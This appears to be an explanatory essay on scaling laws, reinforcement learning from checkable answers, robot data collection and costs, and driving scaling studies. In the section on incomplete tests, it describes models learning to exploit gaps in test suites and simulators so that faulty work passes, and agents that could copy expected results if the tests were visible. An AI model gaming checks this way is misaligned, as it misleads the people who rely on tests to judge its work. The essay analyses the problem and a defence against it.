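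Correlation in time has two opposite effects. In Cagnetta's theory it is what the model learns from, but it also means that successive recordings contain little that is new. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) isolates the second effect in artificial series where each value is ρ times the previous one plus fresh noise. There, n recorded values are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

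independent ones, and the exponent does not change. With ρ = 0.99, an hour of video at 30 frames a second would shrink from 108,000 frames to about 540. Real video is not such a simple series, but the calculation fits the robot experiments summarised in *Teach and Grow* (2026), where new objects and environments often helped more than further recordings of the same conditions.

The skill theory applies to robots mainly through rare situations, and a robotics laboratory can choose which situations to record, which developers of text models mostly cannot. If it stages equal numbers of examples of every skill instead of waiting for them to occur naturally, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the data, and the data exponent rises from a/(a+1) to a. Whatever the value of a, this halves the factor by which the data must grow to halve the reducible loss. With a = 0.1, that factor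 is still about 1,000, down from about 2,000, and the laboratory would have to know in advance which rare skills to stage.

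## Learning from checkable answers in code and mathematics

A model that learns from recordings can learn a rare skill only if the recordings contain enough examples of it, and code models need an unusually large amount of data. In code and mathematics, a model can get around this shortage by producing its own attempts and learning from the correct ones, because a computer can run a program against tests or check a proof line by line. Answers that a program can mark right or wrong are called checkable answers. They make it practical to improve models on a large scale through a second method, reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

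### How the loop works

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version. A language model with 8 billion parameters receives 48 mathematics problems at a time and writes 16 solutions to each, with room for about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before the final solution. A program marks each answer, for example with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training algorithm then compares each score, $r_i$, with the average score on the same problem:

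$$a_i = r_i - \bar{r}.$$

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The next update makes the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. The updated model then attempts more problems. In the longest training run, this cycle repeated 7,400 times.

When all 16 solutions succeed or all fail, every $a_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Practice therefore works best on problems that the model solves some of the time. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, a group of 16 contains a success only 1.6% of the time. Among easy problems, Khatri's team permanently dropped those that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

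Developers can also keep the correct solutions and use them as ordinary training text. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions filtered in this way from the output of a larger model. One of the two, Google's Gemma, afterwards did worse in every area they tested outside mathematics.

Checking can be used to create new problems as well as new solutions. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, had a language model write database queries, ran them, and built tests from the results. The model then wrote a question to match each query, so the answer was known before the question was written. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other fields where a program can check answers, including formal logic, games and factual questions that can be looked up in a database.

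### Why practice is cheap

In Cheng's experiments, each step of reinforcement learning used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each. Over 200 steps that makes about 1.6 million attempts. A robot that folded one shirt a minute, day and night, would need about three years to make as many. Four properties account for most of the difference:

| Property | Code and mathematics | A physical task such as folding shirts |
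|---|---|---|
| Instant marking | A program compares the answer or runs the tests | A person or a camera system has to judge the fold |
| Perfect resets | Every attempt starts from identical text and files | Someone has to crumple the shirt again, never in quite the same way |
| Parallel trials | More processors run more copies | Every extra trial needs another robot and table |
| Harmless failure | The computer discards the wrong answer | A bad movement can tear the shirt or damage the gripper |

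Resets matter because the loop learns by comparing attempts at the same problem. If the starting positions differ, some of the difference in scores is luck, and a robot would need more trials to find out which movements helped. Simulators restore most of these properties to robotics, but they copy the world imperfectly. Some software work also lacks these properties, since nobody can fully undo a bad update to a live payment system.

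Additional parallel attempts at a problem have diminishing value, even when they are easy to run. *IsoCompute Playbook*, a study of how to divide reinforcement-learning compute, finds that the best number of parallel attempts per problem grows with the compute budget and then levels off.

### How far the gains can be predicted

Khatri's team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) on finding out whether performance follows a predictable curve. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct, on 1,000 problems held back from the training collection. A power law fitted these results less reliably than an S-shaped curve:

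$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. For the team's best recipe, ScaleRL, B was about 2. A run with that value makes 20% of its gain by half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% by twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% by four times. Most of the improvement therefore comes within a narrow range of compute, and adding more after that raises the pass rate only slightly unless something raises the ceiling.

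Several choices raise the performance ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer reasoning slowed progress at first but led to higher ceilings, so a team that judged them on short runs would have rejected both. Model size also helped a great deal. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

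For the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the rest, up to 100,000. The measured pass rates followed the prediction closely, as they did for the larger model, where the curve was fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and the run continued to 45,000. These are short extrapolations compared with the 190-fold step from Hoffmann's grid of small runs to Chinchilla. Predicting the rest of a run already under way is also easier than predicting the results of a model nobody has started to train. A developer can still use such a forecast to abandon a poor recipe after using half the compute.

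Later work suggests that the ceiling is less certain than the rest of the curve. Cheng's team fitted the S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs. They also fitted a simpler law with no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. On average, both explained more than 99% of the variation. When the team continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained on mathematics alone followed the simpler law, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were good for mathematics but unreliable for coding and planning.

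Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to approach it. The same is true of the irreducible loss in pretraining. Claims that reinforcement learning is near its limit, or far from it, therefore depend on the least certain number in the fit.

Shen's team also examined how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. If this holds more widely, models in a field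 with few recordings will have less data to pretrain on and will also gain less from each hour of reinforcement learning.

Industry reports show the same general shape in less detail. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows scores on the training problems rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, with smooth gains on problems the model had not seen. The post gives no figures for the slope.

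Outside language models, how predictable the gains are depends on how researchers measure them. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games. Average game scores did not extrapolate, partly because designers set the rewards by hand and the totals can rise in jumps. The team therefore compared every pair of agents on the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. In Craftax, a survival game, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning 78% of the time against an agent trained with a tenth of the compute. The Elo law extrapolated well to up to 100 times the compute. However, the best model size in Craftax did not always grow with the budget, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling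 law. The same caution applies to robotics, where people also have to design the rewards.

### Learning during a task

An R² of 0.998 has attracted attention as evidence that AI agents learn from the world as predictably as they learn from text. The number comes from ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of 134 long digital tasks in software, science, optimisation, office work, formal proof and games. Five AI models worked on each task for 12 hours, three times over. They could test their work freely and submit it to a separate judge. Their parameters did not change, so any learning took place in their working files, notes and context. The study concerns a different process from the reinforcement learning that Khatri measured, although it uses nearly the same formula:

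$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

S is the best score so far, averaged over all the tasks, and t is the number of hours worked. R² is the share of the variation in S over time that the fitted curve accounts for. A value near 1 is partly to be expected, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks removes most of the irregularities. Individual tasks had long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.39 for the chosen formula.

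The forecasting test is more informative. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores over the remaining 5.5 hours with a typical error of less than one point. But average scores rose by only 2 to 4.5 points between hour 6 and hour 12, so a forecast of no change would also have been fairly close.

The evidence that the agents learned at all is stronger. On 17 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 after one continuous 12-hour run. The best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1, so extra attempts alone don't explain the higher score. Newer models also improved faster. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about equally, a model from April 2026 gained roughly eight times as much in two hours as one from September 2025.

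One run in the study shows how much this learning depends on being able to fail often without using many resources. An agent had to reproduce the analysis of a gravitational-wave signal, and it submitted 224 versions in 12 hours. Only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The other 197 each used a little computing time, whereas in a laboratory each would have used up materials and a technician's time. The benchmark also excludes tasks whose main difficulty is visual, which leaves out much of what a robot does.

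### Where mathematics stood in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a known estimate. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines, probably more than people had ever written in Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers the next day.

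Three months earlier, an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did improve a long-standing bound on a related question, the fraction of the relevant zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis. On the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had published in September.

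People still had a part in this. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It is unclear from the proofs how much of Claude's ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from better pretraining. Automatic checkers could, however, confirm a proof that no person could read through. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026) reports that Alpöge called his attempt at a readable version an "unreadable travesty of slop" after it passed 250,000 pages.

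Models use the same checkers while they search for proofs. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) describes a simple agent that alternated between writing a proof attempt and checking it in Lean. The agent repeated earlier successes on open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but it cost more on the hardest ones than a more elaborate system did.

### New skills or better use of old ones

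Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds any ability. They think it makes a model more likely to use methods it already learned in pretraining. Their main evidence is that the trained model's advantage over the base model often disappears when both get many attempts. In Cheng's experiments, training usually raised the share of mathematics problems that a model solved at the first attempt, but often lowered the share that it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training also reduced the average number of distinct methods the model used per question from 3.24 to 2.66.

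Sun and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample. They invented a small programming language for sorting coloured robots in a factory puzzle, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model never found a solution in 128 attempts, but it solved all of the puzzles after reinforcement learning.

Rewarding only complete solutions failed because there were none to reward. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. The team then used partial credit as a warm-up before rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. A curve fitted before the jump would have predicted continued failure.

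In Cheng's results, a model also improved on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, both on the first attempt (from 3.8% to 9.9%) and within 1,024 attempts (from 34% to 51%). Reinforcement learning can evidently extend what a model is able to do in practice, mostly on problems it could hardly solve before. On familiar problems, it mainly makes existing methods more reliable, which is still valuable, especially on long tasks.

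### When the tests are incomplete

Unlike a proof checker, which covers every case, a test suite covers only the cases someone thought to include. If a program gives the wrong result on 1% of inputs, twenty randomly chosen tests will miss the fault 82% of the time, and a hundred will miss it 37% of the time.

The problem gets worse during training because the model learns from any attempt that passes. If 1% of its attempts are sound and 2% exploit a gap in the tests, two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are wrong, and the next update makes such attempts more common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says training on checkable answers can fail only through such false passes, but in software that is a large exception. To guard against false passes, EdgeBench keeps its final tests on a separate machine that the agent cannot inspect. This prevents the agent from copying the expected results,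 but hidden tests can also be incomplete.

Formal mathematics has a smaller version of the same problem. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) notes that experts still have to check that the statement is the intended one. Checking a short statement is far easier than checking 17 million lines. Most software has no equally short and exact description of what it should do.

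### Work without an answer key

Much valuable work, such as advising a client or designing a study, has no answer that a program can check. Developers can train a model on checkable problems and hope the skills carry over, or they can train a second model to grade the work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Where and What to Reward?*, using the same small language model throughout. They varied the training questions and the grader but kept the number of questions at 5,000. The grader was either a program with the correct answers or a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences and works without the correct answers.

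| Training | MATH500 (school competition problems) | AIME (harder competition problems) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, marked by a program | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, marked by a reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, marked by a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

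Those who expect wide transfer can cite the second row. Training on mathematics alone raised the coding score by 24 points, although the training questions included almost no programming. It also more than doubled the score on Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended requests. Some of that second gain probably came from the model learning to give a proper reply at all, which it did very poorly before this training. Sun and colleagues also found that skills carried over to harder versions of a problem and to new combinations of familiar parts.

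The sceptics' best evidence is in the last row. Training on chat requests led to an AlpacaEval score twice as high as training on checkable questions did. A model trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, all with known answers, still scored only 30.3. Sun's models mostly failed when a problem called for a new kind of solution. In Cheng's experiments, two models practised on identical mathematics problems, but on many tasks in other fields one improved and the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that training favours some methods and suppresses others, so a model improves on tasks that need a favoured method and gets worse on tasks that need a suppressed one.

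Both sides can be right about different stages of training. A short period of practice on checkable problems improves performance broadly, but the gains then level off well below what direct training on open-ended work achieves. These experiments used small models and tested open-ended work only with single requests, so they provide little evidence about a month-long project.

The reward model's results also complicate the usual explanation for progress in code and mathematics. Training with it worked almost as well as training with the program on most mathematics tests, without the reward model being given any correct answers. In runs this short, exact marking was hardly necessary, perhaps because training mostly drew out abilities the model already had. Training with the program did better on the hardest problems, with an AIME score of 14.3 compared with 11.7 for training on chat. Sun's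 puzzles, which the model could not solve at all beforehand, required exact marking to complete the training.

Longer training is a harder test for a reward model, because the model being trained has more time to find answers that score well without being good. Yin's runs were short, at about 25 GPU-hours each, or 1/4,000 of Khatri's longest run. Another model also judged the open-ended tests, and it may share some of the reward model's biases. However, the gap remained when the Arena-Hard scoring controlled for length and formatting.

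Reward models therefore look like a partial substitute for checkable answers, good enough to improve open-ended work but less trustworthy the harder a developer trains against them. They also cost more to run. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes a choice between outcome checks, which are cheap but carry little information, and learned graders, which can assess each step but cost more. Robot laboratories face the same choice when they use learned critics, and they also have to pay for the robots' attempts.

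## Where physical-world data come from and what they cost

Developers of language models started with a ready stock of text, but no comparable stock of robot data exists, so a robotics laboratory has to pay for its recordings as well as its trial and error. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, a thousand times what GPT-3 trained on.

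Text also contains the answers a model is trained to predict, because the next word is already on the page. A robot has to learn movements, so its training examples must pair camera images with motor commands. These pairs exist only if someone ran a robot and recorded both. This is why, as Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *DROID*, nobody can easily scrape them from the internet.

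### Steering a robot by hand

The most direct method is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. For DROID, a shared collection of everyday manipulation tasks, each team had a robot arm on a wheeled desk, three stereo cameras and the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset. Collectors wheeled the desk to a new scene, calibrated the cameras and listed the tasks they could do there. Software then picked tasks from the list at random and occasionally prompted the collectors to change the lighting or move some objects. After recording about 20 minutes of motion, they moved to another scene.

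In twelve months, 50 collectors with 18 robots made 76,000 successful recordings and about 16,000 failed ones. The successful recordings total only 350 hours, or 7 hours per collector and 19 hours per robot. The collectors worked at research institutions, and a full-time crew would record many more hours with the same robots. But moving and calibrating equipment and tidying up take time in any setting and produce no data.

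Equipment is becoming a smaller part of the cost. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, prices one complete two-armed system at about $20,000, and *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes another that costs less than $6,000. Over 2,000 hours of use, $6,000 comes to $3 an hour, so in most countries the operator's wage would be the larger expense. Ten times the data takes ten times the operator hours. *GR00T N1* (2025), which presents a model for humanoid robots, likewise states that robot data "scales linearly with human labor".

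The recordings also vary in quality. Operators often cannot feel what the gripper is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and Potter believes only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful. A larger share of DROID was usable. *MolmoAct2* removed long pauses and recordings without a valid instruction, and kept 74,604 recordings, or about 329 hours at DROID's rate of 15 steps a second.

### Recording people instead of robots

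A cheaper approach is to have people record demonstrations with a handheld gripper, which has a camera and the same fingers as the robot and costs a few hundred dollars. With one design, called UMI, three people recorded 1,400 demonstrations at 30 locations in 12 person-hours, according to *Physical AI*. The finger movements transfer directly to a matching robot. But the recordings contain no data on the arm's joints, so the robot may be unable to make a movement that was easy for a person. Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of such recordings, compared with 7,200 hours that it collected on real robots.

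Recording with a head-mounted camera costs even less, since people can wear one while doing their usual work. *Physical AI* also describes an experiment called EgoMimic, in which an hour of first-person recording produced about 1,400 demonstrations and an hour of teleoperation produced 135. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) reports that a Chinese clothing factory pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour to wear a camera. The data company Mifeng pays members of the public a base rate of 20 yuan per usable hour but rents them the equipment for 19 to 39 yuan a day, so someone who films for only an hour may earn nothing.

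Filming is only part of the cost. An unnamed industry expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimates that recording data costs about 100 yuan an hour and preparing them for training costs 500 to 700. According to 易, data recorded without a robot sell for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. Sellers could not charge so little for long if they paid that much for preparation, so the figures probably refer to different amounts of cleaning and labelling.

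Simulation removes most of the labour of collecting robot demonstrations. To train GR00T N1, NVIDIA made 780,000 simulated recordings in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. The software cut a small number of human demonstrations into segments, each involving one object, and shifted the segments to fit new object positions. It then joined them, replayed the result in a physics simulator and kept the successful attempts. NVIDIA also used video models to generate 827 hours of footage from 88 hours of teleoperation.

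The sources differ in what they record:

| Source | Robot commands | Hand or gripper motion | Force and touch | Physical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Recorded | Recorded | Sometimes recorded | Real |
| Handheld gripper | Missing | Recorded | Usually missing | Real |
| First-person video | Missing | Estimated, if at all | Missing | Real |
| Ordinary web video | Missing | Hard to recover | Missing | Real |
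| Simulation | Exact | Exact | Computed | Computed |

### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (*Science Robotics*, 2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported teleoperation dataset held about one year of robot motion, which many robots took most of a year to collect. At that rate, robotics would need about 100,000 years to match that amount of data.

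The assumed rate is the weakest part of the calculation. One hundred thousand years is about 876 million hours. A thousand robots recording 16 hours a day would produce 5.84 million hours a year and take 150 years to finish, while 100,000 robots would take a year and a half. If each robot needed an operator, the larger fleet would employ at least 200,000 people in two daily shifts. That would be extremely expensive, but a large industry could pay for it and organise it within a few years.

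People wearing cameras could collect data faster. 易 reports that the Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years from up to 600,000 people, which is only about 17 hours each. If all 600,000 wore cameras for 40 hours a week, they would record 876 million hours in about 37 weeks. At 100 to 300 yuan an hour, the recordings would cost roughly $12 billion to $37 billion. The largest technology companies spend more than that on data centres in a year.

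Actual collections are much smaller but have grown quickly. Around 2023, the largest datasets in robotics research held a few tens of hours, according to a researcher interviewed in Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. The Open X-Embodiment project then pooled about 2,000 hours from many laboratories, and the data company Scale AI later collected more than 100,000 hours in under a year. The robotics company Generalist had 270,000 hours when it published *GEN-0* in November 2025, and over 500,000 five months later, according to its *GEN-1*. The data came from people wearing low-cost devices, not from robots.

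By late 2026 the largest known collections had reached about a million hours. NVIDIA has that much first-person video with head and hand tracking, and has released a tenth of it, according to O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026). Mifeng had passed a million hours by the end of August, according to 凤凰网's *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026). Language-model developers are buying data too, and three leading AI laboratories are customers of a startup that pays gig workers to film physical tasks, according to Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026). A million hours is only 114 years, about a thousandth of Goldberg's target, and these recordings show people rather than robots.

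### An hour of reading and an hour of motion

The target is at least as uncertain as the rate. A person reading 250 words a minute covers about 20,000 tokens an hour, so 876 million hours corresponds to about 17.5 trillion tokens. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which would take 8,000 years to read at that speed, and GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, which would take 1,700. The size of the gap therefore depends on which language model is used for comparison. Human reading speed also has nothing to do with how much a model learns from a text.

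An hour of recording on a DROID robot produces 54,000 time steps, each with several camera images and the positions of seven joints. That is far more raw data than an hour of reading provides, but most steps are almost identical to the previous one. Text is usually less repetitive, because writers tend to leave out what their readers already know.

A household robot doesn't need to know contract law or history, so it could perhaps manage with much less than 100,000 years of experience. It can also benefit from language data. GR00T N1 started from a model already trained on images and text from the web, and needed robot data mainly to learn how to move. But robot data is harder to share than text. *Physical AI* notes that the same seven numbers can produce different movements on two robots, because one may treat them as positions and the other as velocities, or the two may measure them from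 different points.

The 100,000-year figure is therefore weak evidence about when capable robots will arrive. Goldberg used it to argue for another source of data, robots that already do paid work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Once a robot's work covers its cost, recording data from it costs very little extra. Karl Pertsch, one of the researchers behind DROID, told Davison that this would bring the cost of robot data down rapidly. Getting started is difficult because a company will only use robots that are already good enough, and their recordings mostly cover the jobs they can already do.

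### The case for learning by watching

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that the physical world offers more data than text does. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun put the flow through the optic nerves at 20 megabytes a second, which gives

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{7} \approx 1.2\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}.$$

A language model that trains on 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, receives $2\times10^{13}$ bytes, less than a fiftieth of what the child receives. LeCun later used a lower figure of about 2 megabytes a second, which reduces the child's total to $10^{14}$ bytes, roughly the size of the largest text collections.

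Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because a child's view, like a robot's, is repetitive from one second to the next. Comparing hours is more persuasive. A small child handles cups, doors and spoons competently after 16,000 hours, less than a fifty-thousandth of Goldberg's 876 million hours. Evolution may have given children a head start, and nobody has built a machine that learns as efficiently, but children show that learning to act in the physical world doesn't inherently require 100,000 years of data.

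Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding laundry or stacking cups. But video doesn't record the exact finger movements a robot would need to learn, and recovering them from a flat picture is very hard. The GR00T N1 team trained one network to compress the change between two video frames into a short code, and a second to reconstruct the later frame from that code. They then used the codes in place of the missing action data. One code corresponded to moving the right arm to the left, in both people and robots.

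Such a code can describe a visible movement but not how hard the hand was squeezing. Children also push, pull and drop things, and feel what happens. A latched drawer looks like an unlatched one until someone pulls it, so the same picture can precede two different outcomes. A video of the pull shows the outcome but not the force behind it. LeCun's own proposal allows for this by having models learn how the world behaves mostly from video, then adding a smaller amount of data with actions. Generalist reports needing only about an hour of robot data per task after training on people's movements, which suggests that the amount of action data can be small, at least for some tasks.

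### Touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, doubts that any amount of such data will be enough for dexterity. In the 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He also describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to light a match. Brooks argues that speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers had spent decades learning how to capture and process sound and pictures. Nothing comparable exists for touch. In Brooks's view, even a million more hours of video would lack the touch information that dexterity requires.

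Sensors can record part of the contact between a robot and an object. A sensor in a robot's wrist measures the total force but not how it is divided among the fingertips. One fingertip sensor described in *Physical AI* takes 60 images a second, while some force sensors take thousands of readings a second. Reducing those readings to match a video's frame rate can hide the moment when an object starts to slip. A few datasets include contact data. RH20T, a collection of more than 110,000 recordings, has force and sound data for tasks such as plugging in cables and cutting vegetables, and touch data for some of them.

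The lack of touch data is a weaker objection to handheld and wearable devices, because the person using them can feel the object. What they feel shapes the recorded movement, even if no sensor records it. Generalist says its recordings are faster and more fluid than teleoperated ones, partly because teleoperators get no force feedback. A robot can copy such movements as long as its cameras show in time when something goes wrong. The lack of touch data should therefore matter most when the cameras can't see the important event, such as a key catching inside a lock.

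### Where simulation works and where it fails

Simulated data include exact forces, but these are calculated by a program rather than measured. For walking, this is usually good enough. Engineers vary the weight, floor friction and motor delay slightly from one simulated robot to the next, and train one controller to handle them all. If the real robot's conditions are within the range simulated, the controller will probably work on it too. One graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once and teach a four-legged robot to walk in minutes. *Physical AI* reports that such controllers now routinely work on real machines without further training. Walking also tolerates small errors fairly well, since a foot that lands a few millimetres off still holds the robot up and the next step can correct the error.

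Gripping is harder to simulate because friction depends on microscopic features of a surface, soft objects deform, and the points of contact change as the fingers move. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulators also simplify contact to save time. MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, lets touching objects overlap very slightly. This is harmless in most tasks, but a simulated peg may slide into a hole where a real one would jam. Reinforcement learning can exploit such errors, as it does gaps in software tests. Varying the friction doesn't help if the simulator lacks the relevant mechanism, such as the damper in a soft-close drawer.

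In 2019 OpenAI used randomised simulation to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while ordinary software computed which turns to make. In ten physical trials, the hand succeeded six times on cubes that needed 15 turns and twice on the hardest cubes, which needed 26. The result was remarkable for its time, but it required months of large-scale training and a cube with built-in sensors.

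Simulated data work better when the outcome depends mainly on shape and position. On four tasks with closely matched real and simulated setups, fewer than 1,600 simulated recordings were as useful as 200 real ones, according to *Physical AI*. At eight simulated hours per real hour, the 6,500 simulated hours for GR00T N1 would be worth about 800 real hours, more than twice the total in DROID. For plugging in cables, it would take many more simulated hours to match each real one.

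Simulated data can also make up for a lack of real data only up to a point. In a study of robots pushing objects across a table, adding simulated data raised the success rate two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless real data were added too. Improving the simulation's physics helped more than making its images more realistic.

### Why hours overstate experience

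NVIDIA's 780,000 simulated recordings are all variations on a small set of human demonstrations, so they contain far less than 780,000 separate experiences. Real recordings have the same problem to a lesser degree. Two recordings from one kitchen share the table, the lighting and often the cup. Like successive video frames, they are worth fewer independent ones, and survey statisticians have a formula for such clustered samples:

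$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here n is the number of recordings, m is the number per scene, and ρ is the correlation between two recordings from the same scene. DROID has 76,000 recordings in 564 scenes, or about 135 per scene. If ρ were only 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 5,300 independent recordings. Doubling the recordings in the same scenes would raise that number to about 5,500, while doubling the number of scenes, with 135 recordings in each, would raise it to about 10,600. The 0.1 is illustrative, and the formula strictly applies to estimating an average, not to training a robot. But it shows why DROID's collectors were right to move to a new scene after 20 minutes, even though staying would have produced more hours of recordings.

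Many of the cheapest hours come from repetitive work. A sewing worker who wears a camera all year may record the same few seams thousands of times. Ambi's 22 years of data come from robots handling packages, and Goldberg notes that most factory robots do jobs such as welding, which vary even less. Robot makers interviewed in Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) complained that purpose-built collection centres produce data of uneven quality and lack the complexity of real workplaces.

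Companies nevertheless advertise the size of their datasets in hours, and most published scaling curves for robots also measure data in hours, demonstrations or frames. JD.com's 10 million hours could come from 600,000 people filming for 17 hours each, or from 2,500 people filming full-time for two years. The first group would probably film many more kitchens, tools and ways of holding a knife.

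## Evidence from driving, weather and biology

Robot recordings differ from text in that they describe the physical world and are expensive to make, so we can't tell from slow progress in robotics which difference is the obstacle. Fields with plentiful physical data help separate the two. Self-driving cars have logged hundreds of thousands of hours on the road, weather researchers have decades of measurements in a consistent format, and biologists have published the gene activity of about 100 million human cells. Prediction error falls smoothly with scale in all three fields, so the physical nature of the data doesn't seem to be the obstacle. It is harder to determine what the recordings leave out and how to score the results.

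### Scaling on driving logs

The main scaling study for driving, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), comes from Waymo, an American robotaxi company. It used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, more than a thousand times the length of the DROID robot collection. Other software first turns the sensor readings into a simplified scene, with lane lines, traffic lights, and the position and speed of each nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. The models receive this scene instead of camera images. A model receives five seconds of this history and predicts the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. It represents movement as tokens, one for each half-second step, and learns to predict the next token as a language model does.

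The team trained 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million parameters at seven compute budgets, the largest a little over 100 times the smallest. The loss fell as a power law in compute. The best model size grew as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of training examples as $C^{0.44}$, so with ten times the compute, the best model is 4.3 times as large and trains on 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues summarise this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as the data. They are comparing the exponents, so when the data double, the model should become about 2.7 times as large. The margins of error on the exponents are 0.08 and 0.06, wide enough to allow a nearly even split between model size and data, like the one for text.

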